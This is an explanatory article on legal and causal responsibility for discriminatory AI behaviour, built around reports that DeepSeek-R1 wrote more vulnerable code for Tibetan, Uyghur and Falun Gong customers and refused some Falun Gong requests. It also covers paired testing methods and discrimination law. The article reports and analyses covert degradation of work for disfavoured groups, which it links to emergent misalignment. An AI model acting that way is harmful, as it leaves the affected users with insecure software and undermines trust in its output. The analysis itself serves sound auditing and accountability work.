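# Who Answers for Discriminatory AI Behavior When Its Cause Is Unknown

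## One behavior, three possible causes

Discriminatory AI behavior is a pattern in which an AI model treats some groups of people worse than others who make the same request. Responsibility normally depends on the cause, so a company that ordered the unequal treatment is in a different position from one that unknowingly used poor training data. Outsiders often cannot find the cause when the model is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, because the company that trained it keeps the training data and records private. Courts, regulators and customers may then have to decide who is responsible without knowing which of several explanations is correct.

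In a well-known example, the Washington Post reported in September 2025 that the AI model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure computer code when a request mentioned certain groups that the Chinese government disfavors. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* reproduces the article at length. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released the model that January, and anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The American security company CrowdStrike published the fullest account of the experiment behind this finding, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, in November 2025.

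### The experiment

CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, including database access, web development and cryptography. They kept the tasks fixed and varied only the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request. The basic version told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers then added a phrase about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They used 121 versions, which is consistent with 13 named organizations on their own plus every pairing of 12 settings (such as a bank, a hospital or no setting) with nine places, groups or topics (such as Tibet, Uyghurs or none). Because a model's answers vary between runs, they sent every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

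CrowdStrike ran the full version of R1 directly from its raw weights, because DeepSeek's app and API may add filters that could affect the results. A second language model then graded the security of each piece of code.

R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the system prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the rise is 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the baseline. Mentions of Falun Gong and of Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code, though CrowdStrike gives no rates for them. The Post reported that answers to requests for industrial control software had flaws 22.8% of the time at baseline, and 42.1% of the time when the customer was the Islamic State. The Tibet increase looks much smaller when measured from 22.8%, and Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek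 and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of picking out its most striking cases. The next section examines whether the difference is real.

In one of CrowdStrike's follow-up tests, researchers asked R1 for a web application in a prompt about Uyghurs. R1 built a working site with a signup form and an administrator's panel but no check on who was logging in, so anyone could have opened the panel and read the users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar request for a football fan club's website also produced flaws, but much milder ones.

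R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, in 45% of cases. Western models almost always complied. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. In some of these cases, it wrote that Falun Gong was "a sensitive group" and that helping "might be against policies", then planned the code in detail, but answered with a one-line refusal. No outside filter was running, so CrowdStrike concluded that the refusal came from the model's weights.

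CrowdStrike sells security products, and the page that reports the study ends with an offer of a free trial. This commercial interest is a reason to want the full table of results, which the company did not publish, though it does not suggest that the figures are false.

### Three explanations, and a mixture

Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, and other experts offered the Post three possible explanations.

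One possible cause is a directive. The model may be withholding or sabotaging help on the orders of the Chinese government. The term can also cover any other deliberate choice, political or not, by a government, a developer or a company using the model to have it treat a group differently. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* points out that the most secure code in the tests went to American customers, which might mean that DeepSeek was trying harder to win that market. Chinese law offers some support for the idea of a government directive. CrowdStrike cites a rule that AI services must "adhere to core socialist values", along with bans on content that could incite subversion or undermine national unity. But these rules are about content, and a duty to avoid subversive text is very different from a duty to write bad software for a Tibetan bank.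 Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Post that people had worried about this sort of sabotage "largely without evidence".

Another explanation is skewed data. Coding projects from Tibet or Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, may be of lower quality or come from less experienced programmers, while projects connected with the United States may be cleaner. A model trained on both would reproduce the difference without anyone intending it. Models do seem to learn flaws from their training data. *Broken by Default (2026)*, a study of security flaws in AI-written code, found that models consistently failed to guard against a particular memory error in the language C, and suggested that they had learned the omission from public C code, which mostly lacks the guard. Because that flaw affects every customer alike, it doesn't show that the data are worse for one group, which the explanation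 also requires. The Post's experts also mentioned that someone might have tampered with the data on purpose, but then the skew would be the product of a directive.

The remaining explanation is model inference. A model that has learned to associate a region with rebellion might infer that it should respond with flawed code, even though nobody instructed it to and no training example showed it doing so.

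By November CrowdStrike had offered its own explanation, though it warned that it "lacks sufficient information" to say why the code varied. It thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained its models to produce insecure code. It found it more plausible that DeepSeek had added training steps to make the models follow the Communist Party's values, and that R1 had then come to associate names like "Falun Gong" and "Uyghurs" with bad things in general. That association would then have affected the code R1 wrote, an example of what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior elsewhere.

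This explanation combines a directive (make the model loyal) with an inference by the model (write worse code for the disloyal), and the person who gave the directive might not have expected the result. Other combinations are just as easy to construct. Hostile text about Falun Gong in the training data could have made the loyalty training more likely to have this effect, or weak code from Tibet could explain some of the Tibet result but none of the Uyghur one. The refusals and the insecure code may also have separate origins. R1 cites "policies" before it declines, which suggests that someone trained it to decline, but none of the reasoning that CrowdStrike quotes mentions a plan to write bad code.

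Later work on other models has done little to settle the cause. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) found that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the customer was the US government. Booz Allen, a defense contractor, calls in the report for a ban on such models in government and critical infrastructure, but concedes that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally.

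### How a model is made, and where each cause can enter

Making a language model takes at least two rounds of training, and putting it to work involves further choices, often by a different company.

The first round is pretraining. The developer, meaning the company that trains or supplies the model, has it predict the next word in an enormous collection of text and computer code, and adjusts the weights a little after each attempt. Most of the model's information about Tibet or PHP comes from this round. Skewed data can enter most easily here, because no one can read more than a small fraction of the collection. A directive can also enter indirectly. Booz Allen notes that many Chinese models learn from an internet that government information controls have already shaped. If so, a censor made the deliberate choice, perhaps years before the developer collected the text.

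In the next stage, fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller body of material to make it useful and to limit what it will do. Some of this material is example answers for the model to imitate. Some of the training uses rewards instead. The model tries many answers, and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. DeepSeek relied heavily on rewards for R1 and used very little human-labeled material, according to *A Preliminary Study of Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection (2025)*. A developer that wants its model to refuse requests involving Falun Gong, or to praise the Party, would most naturally train it to do so during fine-tuning. But this stage can also introduce skewed data by accident, for instance when the people scoring the answers mark down answers to one group's requests.

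Model inference forms as the weights change, out of whatever the model is learning at the time, rather than in a separate stage. It stays invisible until some prompt brings it out. This makes responsibility hard to assign, because there is no particular decision to point to, only the decisions that made the inference possible.

Training can also carry a behavior from one model into another. CrowdStrike tested a smaller version of R1, made by training one of Meta's Llama models on answers written by the full R1. The smaller model showed much the same biases, often in a more extreme form. A customer harmed by it would be dealing with a product that combines Meta's pretraining with answers from DeepSeek's model.

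The deployer uses the trained model to serve people or to make decisions about them. A software company that builds a coding tool on R1 is one example. The deployer writes the system prompt, chooses whether to put filters around the model, and may fine-tune it again. It could add a directive to the system prompt in one sentence, but it could also trigger the problem unintentionally. In CrowdStrike's tests, the words that changed the model's behavior were in the system prompt, and a company building a tool for a bank in Tibet might well include "for a financial institution based in Tibet" simply to be helpful.

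CrowdStrike ran R1 from its raw weights, wrote the system prompts itself and used no filters, so a hidden instruction from a deployer cannot explain the difference. The cause arose during training or earlier. In a commercial product built on R1, the deployer's settings could also be the cause, and an investigator would have to examine them first.

### Cause, blame and liability

Responsibility can mean cause, blame or legal liability, and a different party may be responsible in each sense. A party causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without something that party did. It deserves blame if it intended the harm, or if it should have seen the danger and took no care. It is liable if a legal rule requires it to pay or change its conduct, and some rules do this without any finding of blame.

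If CrowdStrike's guess is right, DeepSeek caused the insecure code, because its loyalty training produced the association. It is less clear whether DeepSeek deserves blame. In January 2025 hardly anyone expected political training to affect programming, though a developer that ignored the finding after publication would have a weaker excuse. Liability would depend on the kind of claim. A claim that requires proof of intent to harm Uyghurs would probably fail on these facts, but a claim that the product was defective might succeed.

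Suppose a software company read about the study, chose R1 anyway for a customer in Tibet, and tested nothing. The company did not create the bias, but it used a biased model after having notice of the problem. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant thoroughly in the setting where they will use it, and a deployer that skipped this step would find its position hard to defend.

Commentary on the case has often run these questions together. VentureBeat wrote of DeepSeek's political censorship: "DeepSeek knew. It built it. It shipped it." That may be fair for the refusals, but the article also presents the insecure code as part of the same design, which CrowdStrike's own account does not support. A customer can stop using a product it distrusts without proving why the product misbehaves. SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026)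 reported, for example, that the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies in October 2026 to remove DeepSeek products from their systems. A court, however, has to give reasons when it orders one party to compensate another.

### Whether discrimination law applies

US law has two main theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as race or religion, and generally requires intent. Disparate impact means using, without sufficient justification, a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. The nearest European terms are direct and indirect discrimination.

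Only some of the phrases that CrowdStrike tested correspond to a protected trait.

| Phrase in the system prompt | Nearest protected trait | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| run by Uyghurs | Ethnicity, and for most Uyghurs religion | Little, as far as the trait goes |
| run by the Falun Gong | Religion | A court would have to accept the movement as a religion |
| based in Tibet | Ethnicity or national origin, indirectly | The phrase names a place, and a Han Chinese company in Lhasa fits it equally well |
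| based in Taiwan, based in Hong Kong | National origin, indirectly | The hostility may concern politics more than ancestry |
| run by the Islamic State | None | Refusing a terrorist organization is different from refusing Muslims |
| in the context of the South China Sea disputes | None | This is a topic and names no group |

The strongest discrimination cases involve Uyghurs and Falun Gong. Politics connects the phrases on the list, and the main federal discrimination statutes do not protect political opinion. A defendant could therefore argue that the model reacts to a dispute with Beijing and that ethnicity or faith is incidental. That argument seems weak for Uyghurs, since the prompt specified only who ran the organization and mentioned no political activity.

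A larger obstacle is that American discrimination law has no general rule against treating people unequally. Separate statutes cover employment, housing, credit, education and places open to the public, and none covers the security of computer code. The closest fit is probably Section 1981, a post-Civil War civil rights statute that guarantees people of every race the same right to make and enforce contracts. It might reach a paid coding service that gave Uyghur customers worse work. It probably would not reach a model downloaded for free, and it does not cover religion, which leaves out Falun Gong. European Union law goes further on ethnic origin, forbidding discrimination in goods and services offered to the public, but its protection for religion is largely confined to employment. Another problem is that the customers in the test are organizations, while a leak would most hurt the users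 of their software, who never dealt with the model.

The doubt about code would shrink if the same model did other work. If R1's association between Uyghurs and bad things also lowered a Uyghur job applicant's score, employment law would plainly apply, even though the cause would be just as hard to find. For the code itself, Meyers rejects the vocabulary of discrimination. In *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety* (Underhill, 2025), he says of a model whose performance changes with politics, "that's not bias, that's a supply-chain risk". A customer who saw it that way would sue over a faulty product and would not need to show that the fault was related to ethnicity or religion.

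## Checking that the difference is real

A customer harmed by R1's code would first have to show that the model serves some groups worse, whether the lawsuit was about discrimination or a faulty product. A few bad answers to Tibetan customers would not be enough, because language models make mistakes for everyone. The usual solution is a paired test, in which a tester sends the model requests that are identical except for the group mentioned, then compares the results. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In the best-known early experiment, from 2004, researchers answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which applies the method to AI models.

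### Running a paired test

The tester first fixes the wording of the tasks and picks enough of them to represent the work the model will do. The tester then varies only the words that identify the group, which is hard. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked for a salary estimate. Every model estimated more for the men on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the résumés also described the men with words like "decisive" and the women with words like "empathetic". Much of the gap came from these adjectives, because when both versions had the same descriptions, in a smaller test of four models in two recruiter roles, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in only four of the eight cases.

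The tester should then send each prompt several times to measure how much the model's answers vary when the group stays the same. Researchers call this variation the noise floor. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study of six models making clinical decisions, in which 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated prompts led to a different action. A gap between groups has to be judged against the noise floor, and both have to be measured in the same way. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early draft that measured them differently. It divided the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups by the difference between two repeat runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which was interpreted as substantial bias. But six random draws spread about 2.25 times as far as two do, so nearly all of the apparent bias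 was chance.

Whoever scores the answers should not know which group each answer was for. Last, the tester compares each result with a baseline that differs only in the group. This comparison is the weakest part of the best-known figure for R1.

### Which baseline?

CrowdStrike's prompt for a Tibetan control system (27.2%) differs from its plain prompt (19%) in both the place and the kind of system. The right baseline is an industrial control system with no place named. CrowdStrike tested that prompt but did not publish its rate in November. The Washington Post had earlier reported 22.8%, according to Tom's Hardware. On these numbers, 3.8 points of the 8.2-point rise are associated with the control system and 4.4 with Tibet.

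Whether chance could produce such gaps depends on the number of answers. Fifty tasks sent five times each would give 250 answers per version of the prompt, and the published rates fit that assumption, since 27.2% is exactly 68 out of 250 and 22.8% is exactly 57. The standard test divides the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

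Here p₁ and p₂ are the two flaw rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers, and p is the flaw rate in both sets combined. For Tibet against the 19% baseline, z is 0.082/0.038, or about 2.2. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur about 3% of the time (a p-value of about 0.03), which is below the conventional 5% threshold. Against the 22.8% baseline, z is about 1.1 and the p-value is about 0.26. That result is compatible with anything from a 3-point fall in the flaw rate to a 12-point rise.

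The two reports came out two months apart, so they may use different runs. If CrowdStrike repeated the experiment in between, 22.8% may be the wrong figure to compare with 27.2%. The second calculation is therefore a reason to ask for the missing baseline, but it does not show that Tibet has no effect.

CrowdStrike's list of places also lacks a good control. Apart from the United States, every place on it is politically sensitive in China. A test with Nepal or Norway would help show whether R1 reacts to Tibet in particular or to any less familiar location.

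### Repeated tasks and many comparisons

The calculation above treats the 250 answers as independent, but they come from only 50 tasks. If R1 fails a task for Tibet once, it will probably fail it on most of the five tries, so those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

The Tibet prompt produced about 20 more flawed answers than the plain prompt. These could all have come from four tasks that R1 always solved securely for an ordinary customer and always got wrong for Tibet, with no change in the other 46 tasks. Four tasks would all move in the same direction by chance one time in eight (p ≈ 0.13), like four coin tosses landing the same way. If instead 20 different tasks each had one extra flaw and none had fewer, the odds of that by chance would be about one in 500,000. The overall rates would be the same in both cases, so judging the strength of the evidence requires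 the results for each task. Gao and colleagues faced a similar problem because they used each job posting for four pairs of candidates. They repeatedly drew random samples of postings, keeping each posting's four pairs together, and recalculated the gap each time.

The number of comparisons also matters. With 121 versions of the prompt, 120 can be compared with the plain one. Even if none of the added phrases had any effect, about six of those comparisons would pass a 5% threshold by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.0004 here. The Tibet result has a p-value of 0.03, far above that threshold. With 250 answers per version, a flaw rate would have to reach about 33% to pass against the 19% baseline. The 42.1% that the Post reported for the Islamic State would probably pass, even against 22.8% and even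 if R1's refusal of 61% of those requests left only about 100 answers to score.

Bonferroni is strict, and a better-planned comparison would need less correction. Across all 12 settings, CrowdStrike should have about 3,000 answers that mention Tibet and 3,000 matching answers that name no place. If the 4.4-point gap held across all of them, z would be about 4 before allowing for repeated tasks, and the correction would cover eight comparisons instead of 120. CrowdStrike may have done something like this, since it writes that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet lead to significantly less secure code. But it doesn't name a statistical test or mention a correction.

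### When the scorer is also a model

The model that graded the code for CrowdStrike used a scale from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human analyst scored 85 randomly chosen answers to check the model's grades. The model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code, which CrowdStrike calls "reasonably reliable".

Errors unrelated to the group would make the difference look smaller. A judge that is right 91% of the time on both secure and insecure code would turn a true 10-point gap into 8.2 points. Errors that depend on the group are more dangerous because they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of secure code in ordinary answers and 15% when the code mentions Tibet. If four-fifths of the code is secure in both cases, the judge's labels will show a false gap of 8 points. The check on 85 answers could not have caught this, because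 it covered fewer than one answer per version of the prompt.

Models can judge the same work differently depending on what they are told about it. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four models agreed less with the same statements when told that "a person from China" had written them. The drop was largest, at 6.18%, for DeepSeek's reasoning model. Models that judge code are also easy to sway. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) added comments to programs without changing what the programs did. A comment that misdescribed the task cut GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java code from 86.5% to 59.8%, and comments such as "I'm new to coding" lowered its accuracy on correct code by four to six points.

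Code written for a named group often contains the group's name. R1 titled the site it built in CrowdStrike's follow-up test "Uyghurs Unchained", so hiding the original prompt from the judge would not have hidden the customer. Evaluators have to remove comments, titles and identifying names before scoring, and check the judge's accuracy separately for each group. Running the code and attacking it is better where possible, because an attack can expose a missing login check regardless of who the customer is.

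### The four-fifths rule

A difference can be real and still be too small to matter. For hiring in the US, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 1978) provide a rough test of size. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if 50% of White applicants and 35% of Black applicants pass a test, the ratio is 0.70, which is below the four-fifths threshold. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. The guidelines' legal future is uncertain. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has called their reading of the law unconstitutional, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*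 reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them.

The rule does not apply to computer code, but an auditor might borrow it by treating secure code as the favorable outcome.

| Comparison | Flaw rates | Ratio of flaw rates | Ratio of secure-code rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system in Tibet, against no added phrase | 27.2% and 19% | 1.43 | 0.90 |
| Control system in Tibet, against control system with no place | 27.2% and 22.8% | 1.19 | 0.94 |
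| Islamic State, against control system with no place | 42.1% and 22.8% | 1.85 | 0.75 |

Against the plain baseline, the Tibet result passes comfortably with a ratio of 0.90, although flaws are 43% more common. A ratio of successes hides differences in rare failures. If a model's flaw rate rose from 1% to 10% for one group, the ratio would still be 0.91. A ratio of failures can make tiny differences look large, since it doubles when flaws rise from one in 10,000 answers to two. The gap in percentage points, here 8.2, or 82 extra flawed programs per 1,000, is the most useful figure for estimating total harm. None of these measures accounts for how serious the flaws are.

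Refusals can matter more than the choice of measure. R1 refuses 45% of requests for Falun Gong. Assuming it rarely refuses ordinary customers, Falun Gong customers would get secure code only about 55% as often, even if the code R1 wrote for them were as secure as anyone else's. That is well below the 80% required by the four-fifths test. An auditor who scores only the completed code would miss this disparity.

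### Recent tests of hiring and lending

Gao and colleagues ran one of the largest paired tests of hiring. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings. Only the name differed within each pair, and the model answered yes or no to a phone interview for each candidate. GPT-3.5, from 2023, advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. To test whether the gap could be due to chance, the researchers used only the pairs with different answers, since a pair with matching answers favors neither candidate. This method, McNemar's test, works for any paired comparison with yes-or-no answers.

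The 13 newer models showed no such preference for White names. Seven favored Black names by 0.61 to 3.01 points after a Bonferroni correction, and most also favored women. Gao and colleagues suspect that later training to improve the models' behavior overcorrected. Morla and colleagues found that White male names scored lowest in the few hiring tests where names made a detectable difference, though the effect was small.

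Lending produced a very different result. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on two versions of 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighborhoods with large minority populations. One version kept the original neighborhood, and the other replaced it with a mostly White neighborhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models denied the minority-neighborhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications with the original neighborhood and 34.0% with the mostly White one. The approval ratio is 0.69, which would fail the four-fifths test. The fourth model, from Mistral, denied both versions at almost the same rate, but when it denied both versions of an application, it usually listed more reasons for the minority neighborhood.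 Telling the models to ignore the neighborhood did not reliably reduce these differences.

In the hiring test, Llama-3.1-8B favored Black names more strongly than any other model did. It therefore leaned toward minority applicants in hiring and against them in lending. The hiring test used names as cues, while the lending test used a neighborhood's minority percentage, which may explain part of the contrast. Either way, neither an employer defending a hiring tool nor a plaintiff challenging it can rely on results from lending.

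Some careful tests find no significant differences. In their larger study of pain treatment, Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons across 24 model configurations, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also cite a test of hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of 36 planned comparisons did. But an imprecise test can miss a real difference. Young and Matthews's smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

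### What to require before asking about cause

An investigation into cause is expensive, and it is wasted if the difference turns out to be noise. Before starting one, a court or auditor should ask for:

- the results for every group and setting tested, including those that showed nothing, with refusals counted separately
- a main comparison chosen in advance, against a baseline that differs only in the group, plus an uncontroversial group as a control
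- an analysis that allows for repeated tasks and for the number of comparisons
- blind scoring, with the scorer's error rate for each group
- the size of the gap in percentage points, with its margin of error, as well as any ratio
- a repeat of the test by someone independent, on the model version and settings in dispute.

For R1 this is a modest request, because the weights are public. The expert could compare prompts that mention Tibet with prompts that mention no place, and add two control places such as Nepal and Norway. Running 50 tasks five times each in all 12 settings would then take 12,000 prompts, well under half the number CrowdStrike sent to each model. CrowdStrike's report lists the phrases it added but not the 50 tasks, so the expert would need to obtain them or write new ones. New tasks would also show whether the effect extends beyond the original 50.

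## Claims that depend on intent

Suppose an independent test confirms that R1 writes worse code for Uyghurs. A harmed customer must then choose a legal claim. The claim that depends most on why the model behaves this way is disparate treatment, which means worse treatment because of a protected trait.

*Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination* (Páez, 2021) separates two forms of intent-based claim under US employment law. In one, the employer openly sorts people by a protected trait, and its reasons don't matter. In the other, the employer acts on a conscious prejudice that no written rule reveals. Few defendants admit to prejudice, so claimants usually rely on circumstantial evidence, such as disparaging remarks, following steps the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973).

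Discriminatory intent requires more than knowing that a decision will hurt a group. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for civil service jobs, even though nearly all veterans were men and legislators could see that women would lose out. The Court said that a discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" the harm to a group and not merely "in spite of" it. Courts also draw on *Feeney*, a constitutional case, when they apply discrimination statutes.

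### A directive: the iTutorGroup case

Intent is easiest to prove when the software follows a written rule. iTutorGroup hired Americans to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC (2022) alleged in a lawsuit that in 2020 the company set its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* reports that the rule came to light after the software rejected a woman over 55 who had given her real birth date. She applied again with a later birth date and got an interview. This single paired test was persuasive because a fixed rule produces the same result every time.

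The company agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to more than 200 rejected applicants and to stop asking for birth dates before making a job offer. It denied wrongdoing (Claims Journal, *Tutoring Firm Settles EEOC’s First Bias Lawsuit Involving AI Software*, 2023), and no court ruled on the claim. Many reports called it an AI case, but the law firm Seyfarth points out that the complaint described only a form that asked for birth dates and software that applied the cut-offs. The case is therefore a poor guide to how a court would treat a language model. It does show why a directive is simple to judge, since the intent lies in the decision to write the rule, whether or not software applies it.

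If investigators found that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to give Uyghurs flawed code, the intent would be just as clear, even if Beijing had ordered it. The directive would be hard to find, though. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), the best-known article on the subject, notes in a passage Páez quotes that someone could mislabel training examples on purpose and the result would look identical to an accident. Barocas and Selbst conclude that disparate-treatment law does little to control discriminatory data mining. They also think such schemes are rare, because discrimination by algorithms is "almost always an unintentional emergent property" of their use.

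### Skewed data, and what the developer knew

Amazon once built a recruiting tool from ten years of its employees' résumés, most of them from men. Páez recounts that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" or the name of either of two women's colleges. Amazon corrected this but could not be sure the tool had no other biases, and abandoned it. A disparate-treatment claim over the tool's early scores would probably have failed, because nobody had chosen to penalize women.

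The answer is less certain if a company discovers such a penalty and keeps the model anyway. It could cite *Feeney* and argue that it kept the model for its accuracy, in spite of the harm to women. But the criterion in *Feeney* was veteran status, which was neutral and happened to favor men. A manager who knows that a model deducts points for the word "women's" and leaves it running has come close to making the deduction company policy. What the company knew therefore matters as much as when it knew. A report that Tibetan customers get more flawed code describes only an effect, while a good paired test shows that the name of the group changes the code. A developer that ignored that test result would find it harder to call its product neutral.

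The US government tried a similar theory against Meta in 2022, alleging that the company had "intentionally discriminated" through the design and use of its algorithms. Meta's advertising system had shown housing ads for majority-Black areas disproportionately to Black users. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, recounts that Meta settled and added a second algorithm to rebalance the results. The settlement left open whether designing and running such a system amounts to intent.

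### When nobody chose it

Model inference is the hard case. If R1 worked out for itself that Uyghurs should get worse code, the model is responding to ethnicity, but no person decided that it should. There is an argument that the company using the model commits disparate treatment anyway:

1. A company commits disparate treatment when it sorts people by a protected trait and treats one group worse, whatever its reasons.
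2. A model sorts people by a trait if changing only the trait changes its answer.
3. What a model does for a company counts as the company's own conduct.

It would follow that the company is liable even if no one there intended or knew of the difference.

The claim that sorting people by a protected trait is enough for disparate treatment has some support in *International Union v. Johnson Controls* (1991). A battery maker had barred women who could become pregnant from jobs involving lead. The Supreme Court held that this was sex discrimination, even though the company said it wanted to protect unborn children. But Johnson Controls had written its policy and knew what it said. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) argues that intent is a human characteristic, so it is "highly contestable" to call an algorithm's use of a protected trait disparate treatment. Intent is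 the weakest point in the argument under US law, at least until someone tells the company what its model is doing.

The claim that the model sorts by trait is easier to defend. Many computer scientists have assumed that a model cannot commit disparate treatment unless its input includes the trait. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) calls this an oversimplification, because it makes no legal difference whether a system receives a person's race as data or infers it from a photograph. That question doesn't arise for R1, because the prompt included the words "run by Uyghurs". Some philosophers object that ethnicity is a complex social fact that no experiment can switch on and off. The objection has less force here, because the model's only information about the customer's ethnicity is a phrase that a tester can replace.

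Companies normally answer for what their employees do at work. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court held that a supplier of hiring software could be liable as an agent of the employers using it. But a company answers for a biased manager because the manager had the forbidden intent. A model has no such intent, so attributing its behavior to the company does not establish the intent that the claim requires. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes changing the law to address this problem. It lists factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person.

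The argument would also apply to a very large number of models. Gao and colleagues found that several newer models slightly favor Black names in hiring, and by this reasoning every employer using one would be intentionally discriminating against White applicants. A developer that tried to fix the bias might make its own position worse, because deliberately rebalancing the model would be a choice about race, while leaving the bias alone would not. Cofone explains in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that avoiding disparate treatment means ignoring the trait, while avoiding disparate impact means taking it into account.

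### Why the claim is stronger in Europe

European law doesn't require intent for direct discrimination, so the same argument is easier to make there. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that lawyers have been too quick to treat biased algorithms as indirect discrimination, and that some commonly used algorithms discriminate directly. The distinction matters because a company can defend indirect discrimination by showing that its practice is a proportionate way of reaching a legitimate aim, but it generally has no such defence for direct discrimination, however accurate its model is.

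In the leading UK case, *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to anyone who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination because the claimant, a 61-year-old man, would have swum for free but for his sex. He did not have to prove that sex was the council's subjective reason, as XpertHR's *Gender-based criteria are directly discriminatory* explains.

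A claimant can also succeed by showing that the trait influenced the decision-maker's thinking, even unconsciously. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, would extend this to models. She argues that if a hiring model favors men because it was trained on the decisions of recruiters who preferred men, it has automated their bias, and the law must treat the result as direct discrimination. A face-recognition system may instead fail more often on Black women because its training data included few of them. Existing interpretations of direct discrimination do not seem to cover this, although Kelly-Lyth thinks it artificial to deny that these women are worse off because of race and sex. On her approach, a European claim against R1 would be fairly strong if graders had marked down work for Uyghurs, and weaker if the training data just contained little good code from Xinjiang.

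*Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Campbell and Smith, 2022) defines direct discrimination more narrowly, as occurring when the defendant regards the claimant's trait as a reason in favor of the worse treatment. A company that doesn't know its model reacts to ethnicity does not meet this definition, because it doesn't regard ethnicity as a reason for the treatment. Passing the "but for" test is not enough either, since the trait must have had a significant influence on the outcome itself. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who loses her job at a women-only gym for stealing from the changing room. She would not have been in the room if she were not a woman, but the reason for her dismissal is the theft.

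### Proxies

Few real customers state their ethnicity or religion in a prompt. A model can still treat a group differently by using a proxy, a neutral-looking fact that correlates with the trait. The classic American example is redlining, in which lenders and other businesses refused to serve neighborhoods because of the race of the people living there.

Weerts and colleagues divide the proof of proxy discrimination into two parts. A fact about a person must carry enough information to reveal the trait, and the model must use that information in a way that makes the outcome worse. A photograph reveals skin color, for instance, but a system that analyzes photographs may not use it. General statistics can miss a proxy. In a dataset of 48,842 people from the US census, a person's relationship to the head of the household scored only 0.271 as a proxy for sex, on a scale where 1 means the two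 are interchangeable. But the people listed as "husband" were virtually all men, so a model that penalized husbands would be penalizing men.

Courts have not settled how close the link must be. UK courts require that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected trait. The EU's Court of Justice is more flexible, and has said that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous religious or political signs can be direct discrimination, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons. "Based in Tibet" would probably fail as a proxy for being Tibetan under either approach. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice refused to presume a person's ethnic origin from their country of birth, and a company's location is even weaker evidence.

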